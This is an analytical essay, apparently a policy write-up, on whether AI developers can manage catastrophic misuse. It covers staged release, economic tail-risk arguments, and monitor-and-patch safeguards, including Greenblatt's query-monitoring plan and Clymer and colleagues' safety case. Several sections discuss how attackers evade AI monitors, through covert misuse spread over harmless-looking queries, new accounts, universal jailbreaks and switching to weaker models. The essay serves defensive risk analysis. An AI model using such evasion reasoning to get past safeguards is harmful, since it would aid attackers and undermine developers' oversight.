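Developers may learn some of what they need to know about a model only by releasing it. Millions of users try many attacks that hired testers don't think of, and monitoring can pick up real attackers' methods only once those attackers have access. OpenAI has long used this argument to justify releasing models in stages, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

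If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble one period later and has lost a period's income. Waiting is then better than immediate release only when C is above 400, and in that case the developer should not release the model at all. If there is an even chance that waiting reveals the truth, waiting is better than immediate release when C is above 305.

The developer also has options short of a permanent, full release. Suppose it releases the model to everyone, learns by the end of the first period whether the model is dangerous, and withdraws it if so. If half of the risk falls in each period, this is worth 19.5 − 0.025C. Alternatively, the developer could run a small trial with trusted users that earns 1 unit, carries a tenth of the risk and also reveals whether the model is dangerous. That is worth 10.5 − 0.005C.

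| Choice | C = 100 | C = 300 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release for both periods | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Release, then withdraw if dangerous | 17 | 12 | −5.5 |
| Small trial, then decide | 10 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For the two smaller losses, learning by deployment is the best policy. For a loss of 1,000, learning by deployment is worse than never releasing the model. The developer should then wait if private tests can reveal the truth, or run a small trial if they can't. Developers can withdraw only hosted models, so the developer of an open-weight model has to choose a policy from the other rows.

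The table probably makes both kinds of release look better than they are, because it assumes that the developer can discover the danger from something other than the catastrophe. Developers learn a lot from deployment about frequent events, such as jailbreak attempts, but much less about whether someone could use harmful answers to build a working weapon, because serious attempts are rare.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

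These examples assume a known 5% chance of danger and a single number for C. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when nobody knows the odds of the very worst outcomes. His main example was global warming, but his argument is general.

The argument starts from the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Under the standard assumption of a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable each time a society's consumption falls tenfold. Whether extreme falls matter to today's decisions depends on whether their probability drops faster than the value of an extra dollar rises.

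Suppose first that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1, centred on today's level. The probability density at 1% of today's consumption is about 2,800 times lower than at 10%, and the density at 0.1% is about 570,000 times lower than at 1%. These factors far exceed 100, so an analyst can safely ignore the extremes.

But economists have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, and it might be larger than they think. Weitzman showed that averaging over the possible values produces a "fat tail", in which the density falls only as a power of the size of the disaster. With a fourth power, for example, the density falls 16-fold between 10% and 1% of today's consumption, about 5-fold between 1% and 0.1%, and about 3-fold between 0.1% and 0.01%. The value of an extra dollar still rises 100-fold each time. If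 we multiply the density by that value and add up the results over ever worse disasters, the total has no limit. Society should apparently give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption in the future. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes the problem.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. People would die long before their consumption reached zero, so he set a minimum level of consumption. That minimum depends on λ, which measures how much people would pay to avoid destruction. For one person's life, λ is roughly 100, meaning the person would give up 1% of their consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Weitzman presumed that λ was much higher for a whole civilisation. The theorem describes what happens as λ grows without limit.

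With λ at 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, he calculated that society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid it. Under his assumptions, if q is the probability of the catastrophe, the share works out as

λq / (1 + λq)

If λ is 100 instead, the answer falls to 33%. If λ stays at 1,000 but the catastrophe is a thousand times less likely, the answer falls to 0.5%. So the floor removes the infinity, but the answer still depends almost entirely on λ and the probability of the catastrophe, which are both extremely hard to estimate.

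Weitzman thought the theorem mattered much less when something limits the total damage, such as when only a small part of society's wealth is exposed. Damage from card fraud is limited in this way, and so is damage from most misuse of AI, probably. But he listed biotechnology, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among perhaps half a dozen risks whose worst cases might compare with climate change, although he felt that none was nearly as critical.

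Weitzman worried less about biotechnology because, he argued, evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, so genes that escape from modified crops are unlikely to outcompete wild plants. That argument applies to farming accidents and gives little reason to worry less about a person who sets out to cause a pandemic. He also observed that climate disasters develop slowly, which leaves more chance to learn and change course than a biological disaster might.

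### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thought that Weitzman had claimed too much. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet.

One of those conditions is that people's welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagined an asteroid that could destroy all consumption unless society spent $10 trillion to deflect it. Under these preferences, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic. Societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be prohibitively expensive.

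Nordhaus also distinguished two ways in which extreme events can affect a decision. Suppose planners are deciding how far from an earthquake fault people may build. They consider the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. The safe distance may eventually settle at some figure, so the planners get an answer even though rare earthquakes affect it. Or the distance may keep growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, so that no distance is best. The dismal theorem describes the second situation, which he called "strong tail dominance".

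To see whether real disasters look like that, he examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, but the largest falls were rare enough that strong tail dominance would require a relative risk aversion of at least 4, twice the figure Weitzman had used.

This is decent evidence about wars, revolutions and oil shocks, but weaker evidence about a global pandemic. Countries whose economies collapsed during those years could still trade with others or receive aid from them, and no disaster in the period brought down the whole world economy. Historical records also can't include a catastrophe that nobody survived to record.

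Nordhaus's most useful objection for AI is that the dismal theorem contains no policies. An enormous expected loss is a reason to pay for a measure only if the measure reduces it. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on deflecting smaller ones. Similarly, if every capable attacker would switch to an open-weight model, the size of the catastrophe would not affect whether a better safeguard on a hosted model was worth its cost. But the size would matter a great deal if the safeguard stopped even a few attackers who had no good substitute.

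Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that he cared about the basic ideas and not the particular mathematics, which he called somewhat arbitrary. He pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of preferences Nordhaus was now criticising. He also argued that small changes in how economists model extreme damage can lead to very different policies. Weitzman (2011) argued the same in a later exchange.

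Nordhaus and Weitzman agreed more on practical matters than on the theorem. Nordhaus accepted that rare events are sometimes extremely important, and his examples ranged from earthquakes to "robotic enslavement". Weitzman accepted that nobody knew how much extra caution his result justified. The criticism refutes the infinite willingness to pay, but not his claim that analysts shouldn't round small, uncertain probabilities down to zero.

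### Irreversible losses on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to turn such arguments into rules for governments. In "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006), he proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This applies Arrow and Fisher's idea to law. For potential catastrophes, he recommended special precautions, partly because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss. Politicians may also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

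Sunstein didn't want governments to take precautions regardless of the consequences, since precautions carry risks of their own. He also thought "irreversible" was too vague to settle much, because every loss is irreversible in the sense that time passes. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) distinguished losing the flexibility to act later from losing something unique. The two-period example captures the first kind of loss well. It represents the second only by assigning a value to C, and people may reasonably disagree about how large C should be when the loss is a civilisation.

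Restrictions can cause irreversible losses too. The OECD notes that a policy's benefits and costs may both be irreversible. Weitzman made the same point about climate policy, where a society might sink huge sums into clean energy and later learn that it had needed less. If an AI developer's biology filter delays a vaccine by a year, the deaths that the vaccine would have prevented during that year are also irreversible.

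The two-period example can include harm from delay. Suppose waiting causes a permanent loss of D in addition to the lost income. Waiting is then worth 9.5 − D, and it beats immediate release only when C exceeds 210 + 20D. Each unit of harm from delay raises the threshold by 20 units because that harm is certain, while the catastrophe has only a 5% chance. If D is greater than 9.5, waiting is worse than abandoning the model.

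### Worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, Bruce Schneier (2010) objected to the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. When a moderator at a security conference that year asked panelists for their nightmare scenarios, his was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. He was thinking particularly of terrorism and airport security.

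In the two-period example, someone who treats the 5% danger as a certainty will value immediate release at 20 − C and refuse it whenever C is above 20. If C is 100, they give up a release worth 15 on average. Schneier is right to call this reasoning half of a cost-benefit analysis. But if C is 1,000, releasing the model for both periods loses 30 on average even with the danger at 5%, so a developer can refuse to release it without worst-case thinking.

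Schneier also complained that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. Someone could argue for releasing a model because it might design the drug that stops the next pandemic, and someone else could argue against releasing it because it might help start one. Asking both people for probabilities makes their claims comparable, but it won't settle the argument if both probabilities are guesses.

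Schneier also objected that worst-case thinkers misplace the burden of proof. They demand proof that a disaster is impossible, whereas he thought that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. In his examples, that mostly meant governments that wanted new security measures. But a developer that releases a more capable model is also proposing a change, so under his rule the developer should have to justify the release. His rule doesn't require the developer to prove that misuse is impossible. Neither does the formula for repeated attempts, where a p of 1 in 100,000 is very demanding but still above zero.

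Schneier's last objection, that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance", is the hardest to reconcile with Weitzman. Schneier thought people were using what they didn't know as a reason to act, but Weitzman's theorem implies that ignorance about extreme outcomes can be a good reason for caution. Simple arithmetic partly supports both views.

Suppose experts think p could equally well be 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one successful attack would be 0.1%, 1%, 9.5% or 63%, which averages about 18%. An analyst who picked a single p from the middle of the range, about 1 in 32,000, would report a chance of only 3%. Not knowing p makes the risk much larger than the middle estimate suggests, as Weitzman would expect.

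But most of that 18% comes from the highest value of p. If the experts included 1 in 1,000 only because they could imagine it, Schneier's objection is strong, and dropping that value lowers the average to 3.5%. The mathematics shows that a low failure rate per attempt can still add up to a serious risk, and that the possibility of learning can justify delaying a release even when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The number of attempts, their chance of success, the size of the loss, and the benefits and drawbacks of a restriction have to be estimated separately. Some measurements of these inputs are more useful than others. In this example, evidence that ruled out a p of 1 in 1,000 would cut the estimated risk by about four-fifths, whereas evidence that ruled out 1 in 1 million would raise it by about a third.

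## The time between a broken safeguard and an attack

A developer can reduce the chance of a successful attack by making its model harder to jailbreak. It can also accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and stop the attacker before the weapon is finished. If the second method works, penetrate and patch might be good enough even when nobody can undo a successful attack.

Whether a developer can respond to a broken safeguard before it enables an attack depends on timing. Suppose the developer notices the failure after d days and takes another r days to fix it or cut off the people exploiting it. An attacker who needs h days of the model's help will get all of it unless d + r is smaller than h. Banks can tolerate responding too late because they can refund the money. If an attacker needs three months of help to make a pathogen, a developer that notices and fixes the failure within two weeks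 would cut off that help before the attacker had enough.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies on this reasoning. The company expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It said it could often fix a vulnerability within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that problems requiring a new kind of defence would take weeks to months. Its policy at the time required it to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe.

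### A monitor that misses 95% of queries

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that developers could prevent catastrophic misuse of models no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2. He imagined a small team of would-be bioterrorists who are not top experts and would get stuck without help. They would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which he took to mean at least hundreds of queries to the model, and possibly thousands.

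Under his plan, the developer trains its main model without biology data and offers a separate biology model to customers who prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Several AI monitors score each query and answer, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the developer bans the user and reports them to the FBI.

The monitors can be quite unreliable and still catch most attackers who need many queries. Suppose experts have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and a competent attacker's query has a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker needs 100 queries and each has the same independent chance of detection, the chance that all 100 escape detection is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches about 99.4% of such attackers before they finish. This reverses Schell's complaint about computer security,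 because the developer needs to detect only one of the attacker's 100 queries.

Greenblatt himself objected that more than 200 people might try and one of them might get lucky. With exactly 200 attackers, the chance that at least one completes all 100 queries is 1 − 0.994^200, or about 70%. The chance of an attack is lower, because that person would still have to build and release the weapon, but 70% is still far too high.

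The result is extremely sensitive to the number of queries an attacker needs:

| Queries needed | Chance that one attacker avoids detection | Chance that at least one of 200 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.7% |

In a footnote, Greenblatt considered whether a model might occasionally give such good answers that just 1 to 30 queries would be dangerous. He doubted that this would help much with bioterrorism, but he thought the conclusion might depend on it. It clearly does, since monitoring of this quality would miss about a fifth of attackers who needed 30 queries and nearly all of those who needed one.

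### Tightening access after the first cases

Greenblatt proposed dealing with the 200 attackers by having the developer react to the ones it catches. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the developer's models, the developer would have to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

If the attackers come one after another and the developer shuts the service down after catching the fourth, the chance that anyone finishes before the shutdown falls from 70% to about 2.3%. Shutting down also works if all 200 start on the same day, because their first queries alone would lead to about ten detections. If the developer instead keeps the service open and cuts each later attacker's chance of escape to a fifth, the overall chance is still about 23%, so the developer would have to keep lowering each attacker's chance as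 more cases came in.

These figures assume that the experts read flagged queries immediately. If the experts take a week and an attacker sends 20 queries a day, the attacker finishes in five days. Greenblatt suggested pausing the accounts of users with many queries awaiting review, which would fix most of this problem.

A harder problem is that the rule responds only to attackers the monitors can detect. An average detection rate of 5% per query could mean that every attacker faces a 5% chance, or that half face a 10% chance and the other half evade the monitors completely. In the second case, the developer would catch only about half of the attackers, however many queries they needed. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) warns that misuse spread across many harmless-looking queries is hard to detect. Attackers who use this method would be much less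 visible than others.

Greenblatt accepted that his plan would fail if someone could consistently fool both the model and the monitors. He hoped bans would stop attackers from getting enough practice to do so. He also wanted developers to test whether it could be done by hiring experts in biology and language models to attempt around 50 varied queries without getting caught. If each query really had an independent 5% chance of being caught, monitoring would catch such a team 92% of the time.

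### O'Gara's case for robust models

Greenblatt was replying to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that more researchers should work on adversarial robustness, meaning a model's ability to behave correctly when someone tries to make it fail. O'Gara thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that the models of 2023 didn't reliably refuse to help with it. He also expected progress to be slow, because after a decade and thousands of papers, the best image classifiers still failed on about 3 in 10 pictures in a standard test where attackers could make only small changes to them.

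O'Gara objected to relying on monitors because they are AI systems too, so attackers who can fool the model may also be able to fool the monitor. Researchers had repeatedly defeated the detection methods that others published.

Humans could read every query instead, but O'Gara estimated that this would be expensive. If a chatbot subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 queries in that time, reading them at 15 seconds each would take 75 minutes. That would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour, so it could use up nearly all the revenue. AI monitors that discarded 99% of the queries as safe would cut the cost of human review by 99%, but this would work only if attackers couldn't get their own queries discarded.

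Greenblatt agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably, but thought developers could manage without them. The attacks O'Gara cited had mostly succeeded against systems that let the attacker keep trying. A developer that uses several different monitors, keeps their details secret and bans people who probe them is in a better position. O'Gara accepted that a 5% detection rate was probably achievable at the time. He worried that new attacks, or models that also handle images, might make that rate harder to achieve, and he pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system.

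Greenblatt's case seems stronger for a model that gives ordinary expert advice in small pieces. O'Gara's gets stronger as each answer becomes more useful, because an attacker needs fewer answers and monitors have fewer chances to notice the misuse. Greenblatt conceded that a handful of answers from a model far better than human experts might be dangerous, but he thought this might happen only after AI had transformed the world. He saw a possible exception in specialised systems for designing drugs or viruses, where a human could screen every request.

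### After the developer catches someone

Greenblatt's 99.4% is the chance of detecting an attacker, which helps only if someone then stops them. Two cases involving threats of shootings ended very differently.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada, and human reviewers banned the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company did not refer the user to the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* adds that she had opened a second account, which the company found only after police named her.

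In the other case, Anthropic reported a woman who had allegedly threatened in a chat with Claude to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, *You are never truly anonymous*, 2026).

Neither case involved a biological weapon, and a referral might not have prevented the Canadian shooting. But OpenAI's rule would work poorly for biological misuse, because the argument for patching relies on attacks that take months, and an attack still months away isn't imminent. A developer applying the same test could detect a would-be bioterrorist at the ideal time to intervene but not tell anyone.

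Bans also achieve little if users can return, which is why identity checks matter so much to Greenblatt's plan. At a 5% detection rate, the developer would ban someone about once every 20 queries. A person who could always open another account would need about six accounts to complete 100 queries, and would keep the answers from each.

Even a permanent ban only keeps an attacker off one developer's models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of breaking safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between leading models in July 2026. An attacker could therefore look for a model that is easier to break, or use an open-weight model, which has no bans.

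### How safeguards become a cost in time

Greenblatt assumed that all attackers were equally persistent. Clymer and colleagues drop this assumption in their example safety case and calculate how much extra time different attackers need because of the safeguards.

The calculation starts with tests by a red team of hired attackers. Experts write requests that represent the steps of an attack, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. Each member's results form a "safeguard evasion cost curve", which plots requests fulfilled against hours spent. When a member's account would have been banned, the developer only warns them, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. It then adds to their hours the time that a separate team needed to recover from a ban.

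Experts estimate how long novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, would keep trying. The paper calls this a "willingness to pay" distribution. Experts also estimate the number of attempts per year, a, and the expected damage from a successful attempt, D.

If f(t) is the probability density for spending time t on an attempt, the risk with no AI assistant and the risk with a safeguarded one are

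R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

where p_none(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after time t in each situation. The uplift is the difference, R_post − R_none. (The paper's printed formula for R_none contains the curve for the unguarded model, but its definitions call for the one used here.)

Nobody can measure p_post directly, so the developer derives it from p_pre, the estimated chance of success with the unguarded model. A novice who sends Q requests a day to that model needs r/Q days to make r of them. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) extra days, then

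p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In words, the novice gets the same answers and reaches the same chance of success, but later.

Suppose safeguards double the time everything takes. Four months with the safeguarded model are then worth two months with the unguarded one. The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Time spent before giving up | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguarded model |
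|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |

The average chance of success is 0.13% with no assistance, 1.66% with the unguarded model and 0.55% with the safeguarded one. With 10 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths from each success, the expected deaths are 130, 1,660 and 550 a year. The uplift is 1,530 deaths a year from the unguarded model and 420 from the safeguarded one, so the safeguards remove nearly three-quarters of the unguarded model's uplift. The developer compares the 420 deaths a year with its threshold.

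About 70% of the remaining uplift comes from the one novice in ten who is willing to spend a year. The answer therefore depends mostly on unusually persistent people, and experts have very few real cases from which to estimate how many there are.

The formula also produces negative uplift when safeguards are very strong, as if the model prevented attacks. If safeguards made everything take six times as long, a novice who spent a year would have a 0.5% chance of success with the model and a 1% chance without it. In reality the novice would probably stop using the model, so a cautious developer should count the uplift as zero.

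### Three months after a universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues don't expect safeguards to stay as strong as they were at release, since far more people will be looking for holes once the model is out. Their hypothetical developer keeps the red team working throughout the deployment and lets it search the internet for new jailbreaks. If the developer predicts from the red team's results that risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped write the safety case, presents this continuous signal of risk as a way to turn test results into decisions.

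Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary. To see whether it might be short enough, they simulated many deployments in which novices start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Novices keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with the unguarded model.

In the invented example, a novice is four months into an attempt when the jailbreak appears. By then they have made as much progress as they would have made in two months without safeguards. Two months after the jailbreak, they have made four months' worth of progress by the same measure, and their chance of success is 2%. It would have been about 1% if the safeguards had kept working.

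Risk in the simulation begins to rise as soon as the jailbreak appears and eventually levels off at a higher rate. It takes three months to cross the threshold because even novices with full access need time, so a developer that fixes the problem within a month of the jailbreak has two months to spare.

Those three months come from the example's inputs, so they don't measure how long a real developer would have. If a developer's normal risk were already just below the level it considers unacceptable, a universal jailbreak could push it over that level almost immediately. A developer that wants time to react therefore has to keep its normal risk well below that level.

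The one-month limit also starts only when the developer identifies the problem. In the simulation, a jailbreak that stayed secret for more than two months would leave too little time for a one-month correction. To prevent this, the hypothetical developer rewards people who report jailbreaks and buys others on black markets. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated would pay $520 an hour if a skilled person needed 50 hours to find one. It thought an attacker was unlikely to find a very effective jailbreak long before any of the people seeking rewards or posting their discoveries publicly.

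This is plausible for novices, who would mostly copy other people's jailbreaks. It is less reassuring about skilled groups that can find their own jailbreaks and have no interest in a reward.

### Answers already delivered

Fixing a jailbreak doesn't take back the answers the model has already given. Suppose a novice in the simulation has made as much progress as they would in two months without safeguards. If a jailbreak then works for a month before the developer fixes it, the novice has three months' worth of progress. The fix slows them down again, but it doesn't return their chance of success to what it was before the jailbreak.

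Clymer and colleagues assume that novices benefit from only a fixed number of requests each day, which limits this damage. In their example, experts judge that more than three requests a day wouldn't help, because the rest of the work happens away from the computer. Under this assumption, a month of unrestricted access gives a novice roughly a month of progress.

Anthropic was less sure. It acknowledged that non-experts might quickly get a very useful plan from the model and then carry it out over a longer period without its help. But it thought that someone with weeks or months to spend was far more likely to benefit from continuing advice, because their work would raise new problems. It "provisionally excluded" the shorter interactions from its main analysis, but said its safeguards would reduce the risk from them too.

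Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Suppose such a jailbreak appears every 100 days and lasts for 10. An attacker with a 60-day project would have access for 6 days on average, which is not much use to someone who needs help throughout. But there is about a 70% chance that the project overlaps with the jailbreak, so the same patching record would offer little protection if the attacker needed only one good session.

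The arguments from Greenblatt, Anthropic, and Clymer and colleagues all depend on attackers needing prolonged help. All three could fail for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might appear. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is difficult to justify when a few requests could cause significant harm, and they leave faster threats as an open question.

### Testing the other assumptions

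Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative, so any error should overstate the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than others.

They treat attempts as independent. A shared cause doesn't change the expected number of successes if the average chance of success is right. The assumption therefore matters only if each of several simultaneous attacks would do more damage than D.

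The simulation also assumes, more doubtfully, that a released jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. News of a jailbreak might well attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If 100 extra novices each got one month with the unguarded model in the invented example, their 0.1% chances would add up to 0.1 expected attacks. That is more than twice the safeguarded model's uplift for an ordinary year, even though the developer met its one-month deadline.

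The calculation also assumes that an AI assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A model that helped someone make a more dangerous pathogen would increase D as well.

The analysis covers only novices, which leaves out some of the people who worry developers most. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Scientists may need fewer answers than novices and may have better explanations for asking. The safety case therefore requires a separate argument that the model can't add significant risk except by helping novices. That argument would be hard to make for a very capable model.

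Developers can choose cautious values for inputs they don't know, but the errors multiply. If a developer triples experts' best guesses for four multiplied inputs, and those guesses were correct, it will overestimate the risk 81-fold. Clymer and colleagues warn that estimates like this could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. If the guesses are too optimistic by a factor of three each, a developer that uses them unadjusted will underestimate the risk 81-fold. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

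It is probably most useful for comparing policies. A developer that doesn't know a or D can still learn that halving its response time would help more than slightly improving its classifier, since the number of attackers, though unknown, is the same under both policies.

### Why cybercrime can tolerate more queries

Greenblatt proposed a looser standard for cybercrime. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so he expected AI to add to the damage mostly by making their work cheaper. To keep damages below $100 million, he thought it might be enough to let no more than 100,000 harmful queries through. That allows an average of $1,000 of damage per query.

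Suppose criminals send a million such queries. Blocking 90% of them would keep the developer within this limit. If the queries were about biological weapons instead, the 100,000 that got through could give 1,000 attackers 100 answers each.

The developer can also treat cybercrime more like a bank treats fraud. Greenblatt suggested estimating the total damage and introducing stricter measures, such as identity checks, once the estimate reached a set level. That wouldn't work for biological weapons, because the first damage could be catastrophic.

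This comparison works best when AI only makes ordinary hacking easier. But ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that individuals acting alone can now carry out attacks that would have been impossible a year earlier. A single attack as damaging as NotPetya would cost 100 times Greenblatt's $100 million limit, however few queries it took.

Cyberattacks can leave much less time to respond than attacks with a pathogen, which require laboratory work. Someone with working malware can release it the same day. Even a patch within one day would come too late to stop an attack that spread as fast as NotPetya.

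## How likely an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack is

Nobody knows how many people will try to start an epidemic, or how much an AI model would help them. Researchers can still break the question into smaller ones, some of which have much better answers than others.

### The parts of an estimate

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from "lone wolves", meaning up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, considered three groups: about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. For each group he multiplied six numbers. These are his figures for the graduates, with his own rating of the evidence:

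| Input | Best estimate | 90% range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 20 million | 10–40 million | High |
| Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 1% | 0.1–4% | Low |
| Share of those who could also get the materials and avoid arrest | 26% | 10–70% | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.003–0.3 per million | Low |
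| Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 10–40% | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | High |

Governments publish how many degrees universities award, which helps estimate how many people have the skills to cause an epidemic. Centuries of data on natural epidemics help estimate how many people one would kill, though epidemics vary so much in size that even good data leave a hundredfold range. There is very little data on how many people want to cause one. AI would mainly affect how many people are able to cause an epidemic and how many it would kill, though it might also tempt more people to try.

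Righetti put the annual chance of such an epidemic from all three groups together at 0.15%, before any further help from AI. His figures imply that two or three people a year begin a serious attempt, which he defines as at least a month of work, and that about 1 attempt in 1,800 causes an epidemic. At that rate of attempts, the 1,000 attempts in the earlier example of repeated attempts would take almost 400 years.

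### Attacks so far

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people and spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. After several failed attempts to make biological weapons, it turned to the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the attack killed 14 people and could have killed hundreds or thousands if the cult had released the sarin as it first planned.

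The deadliest biological attack in modern American history was in 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI's main suspect was an anthrax researcher. By one count that Righetti cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019.

Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Attacks are this rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year.

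One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists have political aims that an epidemic would not serve, and it could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. If attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, better instructions will not lead to many more.

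The other explanation is that most people who want mass death lack the skill to cause it, as Aum did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give that skill to people who are malicious but otherwise average. The large number of peaceful biologists doesn't rule this out, because people who spend years earning a PhD may differ a lot from people who would rely on a chatbot instead.

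Violent people have already used chatbots to plan attacks with ordinary weapons. Police said the soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and federal investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. Righetti cites that bombing when listing ideologies that might motivate someone to start an epidemic, because the bomber thought people should not be born.

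These two cases show that people with violent motives use AI. They provide little evidence about how much it helps them, since people carried out bombings long before chatbots existed. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in 2026 are more relevant to biological weapons because they already had training. However, a company can block someone for suspicious work without knowing whether they intended an attack.

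### Why a clean record proves little

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic. If the annual risk had been 1% for the past 50 years, there would still have been a 61% chance of seeing none. At 0.15%, the chance would have been 93%. By the usual statistical standard, 50 years without such an epidemic rule out only annual risks above about 6%, so we can't tell from the record whether Righetti's 0.15% is too low by a factor of ten.

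The record is even less useful for estimating a risk that is changing. AI models began to outscore virologists on questions about laboratory work in 2025. Two years without such an attack since then would rule out only an annual risk above 78%, and nobody has proposed a risk that high.

Public records also miss attempts that failed early or that the police kept quiet. They contain about eight American incidents this century involving the poison ricin, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If attempts with pathogens are similarly hidden, more people are trying than we think, and each attempt is less likely to succeed, since so few have killed anyone.

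### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Researchers can measure uplift through experiments, without waiting for attacks. The largest such experiment in a physical laboratory is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

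For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, equipment and safety training, but no instructions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%).

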